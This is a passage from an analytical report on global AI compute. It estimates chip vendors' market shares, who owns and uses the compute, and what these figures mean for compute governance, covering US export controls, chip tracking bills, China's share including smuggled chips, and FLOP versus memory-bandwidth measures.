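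Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown may reflect a lull between chip generations (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Nvidia has begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but according to Epoch AI it had booked no Rubin revenue by the end of its July quarter.

Google's TPUs had no such lull that summer. Josh You and Venkat Somala estimate that Broadcom's TPU shipments rose from about 1 million H100e in its second fiscal quarter of 2026 to 2 million in its third, which ended in early August. The third-quarter shipments comprised roughly 800,000 chips, or about 2.5 H100e per chip. That is slightly more than a TPU v7, which fits with Broadcom's statement, reported by Constellation Research, that it had begun shipping the newer TPU v8i. Broadcom also said it was ahead of the version Google is developing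 with another supplier, MediaTek, so the count probably misses few TPUs so far.

Part of the one-quarter doubling in new TPU compute was a recovery from a weak spring. If total sales kept growing 2.5 times a year after the end of 2025, they reached about 6.1 million H100e in Broadcom's second fiscal quarter and 7.7 million in its third. On that assumption, TPUs made up 16% of new compute in the second quarter, 26% in the third, and 22% over the two together, the same as at the end of 2025. Google's share was higher if Nvidia's sales fell below that trend while customers waited for Rubin, but one strong quarter is still weak evidence that Nvidia is losing market share.

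Growth in computing power also understates growth in the work the chips can do. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

### From chips sold to chips running

Chips go into use some time after a vendor records their sale. Nvidia often sells them to a company that assembles servers and delivers those servers to a data centre, where the owner installs them. CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year said it took only weeks.

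Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates installed compute by assuming a delay before chips start running. About 16 million of the 20 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025 if the delay is one quarter, and 12 million if it is two. Sales are growing so quickly that the extra three months lower the estimate by about 25%.

The installation delay hardly affects vendor shares if it is the same for every vendor. Nvidia's share of installed compute would be 67% with a delay of one quarter and 68% with two. The delay would matter much more if some vendors' chips started running sooner than others. In the extreme case where Nvidia's chips take a quarter to install and all other chips start immediately, Nvidia's share would be 61%.

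Retirements have a smaller effect. Epoch AI does not subtract old chips from its totals, because there are few of them compared with recent sales. Removing every chip sold before 2024 would cut the stock at the end of 2025 by 8% and lower Nvidia's share from 66% to 65%. A large effect from failures is harder to rule out. Under pessimistic assumptions, Epoch AI's February 2025 estimate of lost Nvidia capacity rises from 7% to 27%. That would considerably reduce working compute, but it would change the shares only if some vendors' chips failed more often than others.

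Counting chips inside data centres would avoid these assumptions. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites that held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Sales remain the main evidence for the rest.

### Who owns the compute

Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) held 71% of the stock at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held the most, around 5 million H100e or a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). About three quarters of Google's compute was TPUs, which is about 19% of the total stock. This agrees with the TPUs' 18% share, since Google still owned all of them.

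Epoch AI assigns custom chips to the company that designed them, at least up to the end of 2025. For Nvidia's chips, it combines Nvidia's statement that large cloud companies provide about half of its data-centre revenue with analysts' estimates of how much comes from each one. It then compares the results with the companies' capital spending. For example, analysts estimated that Meta provided about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during an AI building boom. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised its estimate for 2025 to about 13%.

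Hyperscalers also pay an estimated 5% to 10% less than other customers for Nvidia servers, so their money buys more chips. If they account for half the market and their discount is d, then:

chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − 0.5 × d) ÷ (1 − d)

This gives 1.03 to 1.06, so Epoch AI raises their chip counts by 3% to 6%.

The table applies Epoch AI's rounded ownership shares to the sales data above. It is a reconstruction, not Epoch AI's published breakdown. All figures except those in the last column are in millions of H100e as of the end of 2025.

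| Owner | Nvidia | Own design | AMD | Total | Nvidia's part |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Google | 1.2 | 3.8 | 0 | 5.0 | 24% |
| Microsoft | 2.9 | not counted | 0.3 | 3.2 | 90% |
| Amazon | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0 | 2.3 | 51% |
| Meta | 1.7 | not counted | 0.6 | 2.3 | 75% |
| Oracle | 0.9 | none | 0.1 | 1.0 | 89% |

The results for Google and Meta match Epoch AI's totals. The five add up to 68% of the stock, slightly below Epoch AI's 71%, so one or two of the other rows are probably a little low.

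Only Google relies mainly on its own chips. Amazon's compute is split about evenly between Nvidia's chips and its own, though either share could be larger because the count of its older chips is uncertain. Epoch AI's data exclude the chips that Microsoft and Meta design. Oracle designs none, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*, and planned to start installing 50,000 of AMD's new MI450 chips in the third quarter of 2026.

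The AMD column is the weakest because it rests on one research firm's estimate that Meta bought about half of AMD's MI300X chips in 2024 and Microsoft about 30%. Epoch AI considers both figures high but also uses them for 2025 because it has nothing better.

Outside the hyperscalers, CoreWeave owned about 850,000 H100e, or 4% of the stock. The AI developer xAI, now part of SpaceX, owned about 550,000, or 3%, and Chinese companies had just over 5%. The remaining 17% or so belonged to smaller cloud companies, national AI projects and firms such as Tesla. Nearly all of it was Nvidia hardware, so Nvidia's customers were much more varied than the table of hyperscalers suggests.

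CoreWeave's holdings are easier to check than most. The company disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. Epoch AI used the chips and power CoreWeave added that year to calculate that each H100 needs about 1,470 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. In 2025 CoreWeave reported only its power capacity, which Epoch AI converted into chip counts using similar figures for Nvidia's newer models. At typical rental prices, those chips would have earned about $4.9 billion that year, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

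### Owners and users

The best-known AI developers own little of this hardware. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Compute used (million H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1.3–2.2 |
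| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 1.0–2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 0.8–1.7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | 0.6–1.6 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 | 0.6–0.7 |

Together they used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the compute in operation if chips take one quarter to install. Google owned far more compute than OpenAI used, but its AI lab may have had slightly less than OpenAI. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and the lab shares the rest with products such as recommendation systems.

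A developer's mix of chips can be very different from the world's. Amazon-designed chips are only 6% of the global stock, but the Trainium2 chips at one site in Indiana provided about 500,000 H100e, or roughly 40% of the compute Anthropic was using. OpenAI's compute came mostly from Nvidia chips.

These developers' choices will probably affect vendor shares more in the future. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was quadrupling about every year, while the global stock was tripling. If the two companies started at 20% and kept growing at OpenAI's rate, they would use about 40% after two and a half years.

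Vendor, owner and user are also harder to match up than they were in 2025. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUs directly from Broadcom, which aimed to supply 1 gigawatt of them in 2026. Epoch AI converts that to about 600,000 TPU v7 chips, which would provide 1.4 million H100e, more than all the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Google is still the vendor of the TPUs Anthropic buys, but no longer owns them. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) also lists Oracle, OpenAI and Meta as TPU customers. Anthropic has also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e of Nvidia chips, from its competitor SpaceXAI.

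## What the shares mean for compute governance

Compute governance means tracking, allocating or restricting AI chips to influence how AI develops. A government might require licences to export the fastest chips, keep a register of who owns them, or buy some for academic researchers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips suit this purpose better than data or algorithms. Governments can detect large clusters because they fill whole buildings and draw a lot of power. They can deny people access to chips, which can't be copied like files. They can measure computing power by counting chips and looking up their speed. And because only a few firms make the chips, a rule has to bind only those firms.

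In the third quarter of 2025, a rule that bound only Nvidia would have covered 64% of the new computing power. Nvidia's 79% share of revenue overstates that coverage. Including Google would have raised it to 85%, and including Amazon and AMD as well would have raised it to 96%. These four American companies designed nearly all the compute that Epoch AI tracks, which supports the claim that a rule would need to bind only a few firms. One firm would be too few, though, because a rule for Nvidia alone would have missed about 1.35 million H100e that quarter, more than Chinese companies are known to have bought in all the years through the end of 2025.

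If the vendors outside Epoch AI's count supplied as much as 10% of new compute, coverage would fall to 57% for Nvidia alone and 77% for Nvidia and Google together.

The right measure also depends on the policy. A chip registry or a location check handles chips one at a time, so its workload depends on the number of units. That quarter would have meant about 2.45 million new entries, only 42% of them Nvidia's. Revenue is more useful to a competition authority assessing whether Nvidia can overcharge its customers. FLOP is the right weight for estimating how much AI a company or country could train and run.

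### Custom chips and shared suppliers

Many chip controls apply at the point of sale, where the vendor must check its customer or obtain a licence before shipping. They work poorly for custom chips because the designer usually keeps the chips. When Google put a TPU in one of its American data centres in 2025, the only sale was from Broadcom to Google. A check on the buyer would have identified Google but not the cloud customers who later rented the chip. Google's and Amazon's chips made up 27% of the compute sold in the quarter used in the worked example. To see who uses those chips, a government would need rules for cloud companies as well as chip sellers.

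Some controls still apply to custom chips. A company that ships its own chip to its own data centre abroad is still exporting it. Google's sales to outside customers, which Shan and colleagues describe, also allow point-of-sale rules to cover more TPUs.

Suppliers offer another point of control. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks three inputs that the leading designers share: silicon wafers and advanced packaging, both from TSMC, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of that memory. A control at TSMC would cover the four American designers whether they sold their chips or kept them.

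Supplier controls, though, are better at cutting off a vendor than at steering chips towards particular users, since TSMC makes a chip long before anyone knows who will run what on it. A limit on one component would also affect vendors unevenly, because two accelerators can need very different amounts of memory, packaging and silicon, as Epoch AI points out.

The United States already uses export controls against Huawei, which relied on TSMC's dies and imported memory until those controls were tightened. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that could fall to about 1% by 2028.

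### Computing power in US export law

US export controls have weighted chips by computing power since before Epoch AI's estimates existed. Their measure, total processing performance (TPP), is:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each number

A chip's TPP is calculated from dense speeds and is the highest result among the number formats the chip supports. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of about 15,800, and its 16-bit speed gives almost the same result. For most chips, dividing TPP by 15,800 therefore gives H100e. The TPU v4 is an exception because it runs no faster at 8 bits than at 16, so its TPP of 4,400 is twice what its H100e value implies.

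Since October 2023 the United States has required a licence to export any AI chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China. Lower limits apply to chips that pack a lot of processing into a small area of silicon, to prevent vendors from selling several small chips in place of a large one. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,370.

The Commerce Department's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, went further and rationed computing power by country. Most countries outside a group of close US allies could each import a total of 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s or 20,000 of the faster B200s. Small orders, up to roughly 1,700 H100s per buyer a year, did not count towards the limit. Large cloud companies could win approval to exceed it if they kept at least 75% of their AI compute in the United States and allied countries and no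 more than 7% in any other single country. A limit on the number of chips would have controlled computing power poorly, since buyers could have filled their quotas with the fastest ones.

The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying.

In January 2026 the department began reviewing licence applications for sales to China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the speed at which the processor can read from memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800, but the B200 does not, because its TPP is about 40,000. The rule also caps the total TPP of a product that a vendor can ship to China at half the total it ships to American customers.

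Few H200s seem to have reached Chinese data centres under this policy. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. The stockpile has more than half as much compute as Chinese companies had legally acquired by the end of 2025, so Beijing's decision about it matters a good deal.

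Congress may soon restrict chip sales to China again. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a set of chip bills in the annual defence bill on 3 December 2026. Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, but Congress had not yet passed the package. One of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and address Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict the machines that make advanced chips.

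The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the options in the draft as inspections, statements from the companies, and "pings". In a typical ping system, the chip exchanges signals with a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance between them. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them.

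The bill could still produce weak checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the version a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose periodic audits instead of pings. An owner who knows when an audit is coming can move chips in or out beforehand. Meanwhile, Nvidia has announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must adopt its tracking software. The software could cover many of the chips most at risk of smuggling, but not other vendors' chips.

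### China's share

Estimates of China's share of AI compute range from 5% to 10%, mainly because they count different things.

| What the estimate counts | China's share |
|---|---:|
| Compute owned by Chinese companies, end of 2025, without smuggled chips | just over 5% |
| The same, plus Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips | about 9% |
| Compute that ended up in China since 2022 | about 10% |
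| Number of AI chips in China | about 18% |

The lowest figure, from Epoch AI, is based on vendors' sales. It covers chips sold to Chinese companies, including the H20 and Huawei's Ascend, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The 10% figure is based on customs records and estimates of Chinese production. It counts chips in the country where they ended up, whoever owns them, and includes data from 2026. By that measure, 72% of the world's compute since 2022 went to the United States, Bogaart and colleagues report. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese outlet SunMedia.

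Smuggling probably explains most of the gap. Sales data count a smuggled chip under the foreign company that first bought it, while Chinese customs may record it when it arrives. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

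Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025. It combines two methods. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100e that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each sells. The methods give similar medians, 530,000 and 700,000, but the 90% interval for the combined estimate runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The main unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI thinks could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

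Adding 660,000 to the roughly 1.1 million H100e that Chinese companies acquired legally gives the 9% in the table. Over the full interval, the share would range from 7% to 13%.

Chip counts understate how much computing power smuggling added in China. China legally imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 1.5 million chips at the usual price. Smugglers brought in around 466,000 chips, but these were mostly H100s, H200s and Blackwells, and they provided three times as much computing power as the H20s. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, compares a similar number of smuggled chips to one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

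China has 18% of the world's chips but only 10% of its compute, which implies that the average chip there is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. The gap is wider at the largest sites. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the leading source of AI compute in China. The United States had stopped H20 exports in April, and after it allowed them again in July, China restricted the imports itself. But this ranking leaves out smuggled chips, nearly all of which were Nvidia's, so Nvidia could still have been ahead. Huawei sold about 530,000 H100e in 2025, and smugglers brought in an estimated 480,000, with an interval of 190,000 to 1.3 million.

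None of these figures includes chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent through the cloud, which current US rules generally permit.

### Peak speed and useful output

The main objection to counting FLOP is that a chip's peak speed can be a poor guide to how much useful work it does. The clearest case is the H20, which counts as 0.15 H100e but has more memory than the original H100 and higher memory bandwidth (4,000 gigabytes a second against 3,350).

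This matters because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new token. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 can read that much about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times, so the H20 writes about 20% faster for a single user. Arithmetic barely limits either chip, because each token takes about 140 billion operations and the H100 can do enough of them for 14,000 tokens a second, the H20 enough for 2,100.

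The H100's extra arithmetic capacity starts to help when the chip serves many users at once, because it can then produce a token for each user from one reading of the parameters. In this simplified example, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 295. Training and reading long prompts also depend mostly on arithmetic capacity. The H20 is therefore weak for training but good for many kinds of inference, and it can't be rated accurately for both with a single number.

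The H200 offers a cleaner comparison because it has the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory. Both chips count as exactly 1 H100e, but Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* reports that the H200 runs a 70-billion-parameter Llama model up to 1.9 times as fast as the H100.

US regulators have partly accepted the objection. When they required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia told investors that it also covered other chips with the same memory bandwidth or chip-to-chip connection speed. The January 2026 rule set a bandwidth limit alongside its TPP limit.

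Epoch AI responded with the Inference Performance Index, in which Li compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. By this index, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of rated compute could do about 75% more of this work.

That growth changes vendor shares because some vendors' chips improved more than others'. The table below recalculates the shares for the third quarter of 2025 using only the chips' published memory bandwidths. This calculation is much cruder than Li's index, and it counts every H100 as an H200.

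| Vendor | FLOP share | Memory-bandwidth share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nvidia | 64% | 67% |
| Google | 21% | 14% |
| Amazon | 6% | 8% |
| AMD | 5% | 6% |
| Huawei | 4% | 5% |

Weighting by bandwidth instead of FLOP cuts Google's share by a third, because the TPU v6e has little bandwidth relative to its FLOP. The ranking of the vendors stays the same, and a rule for Nvidia and Google would cover 81% of installed compute by bandwidth, compared with 85% by FLOP. The drop in Google's share is probably temporary. Google's next chip, the TPU v7, has almost the same ratio of bandwidth to FLOP as Nvidia's B200, so the two measures should agree better for 2026.

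Tests on real models show that custom chips compete well with Nvidia's on cost. Shan and colleagues found that the TPU v7 delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 on one large model. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) found that Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's TPUs matched or beat Nvidia's GB300 on the cost of generating tokens. These results combine speed with price, so they can't show whether a TPU does more work per rated FLOP. But they suggest that Nvidia's share of spending overstates its share of the computing work.

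There is still a good case for keeping FLOP as the main measure. Epoch AI calls operations per second "the single most useful metric" because AI chips exist to perform operations. Vendors publish the figure for nearly every chip, whereas an inference score depends on which models and tasks the tester chooses and changes as software improves. Measuring chips in FLOP also shows how quickly they could reach the training thresholds set in law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. At 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, 10,000 H100s would perform that many in about 15 days. FLOP seems the best single measure for estimating who could train a large model. Estimates of inference capacity need a second measure as well, especially for China, whose H20s have far more bandwidth than their H100e value suggests.

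Even a perfect measure of compute would not fully measure AI capability, because better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same compute. If algorithms keep improving, a fixed limit on chips, like the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, would allow more capable models every year.
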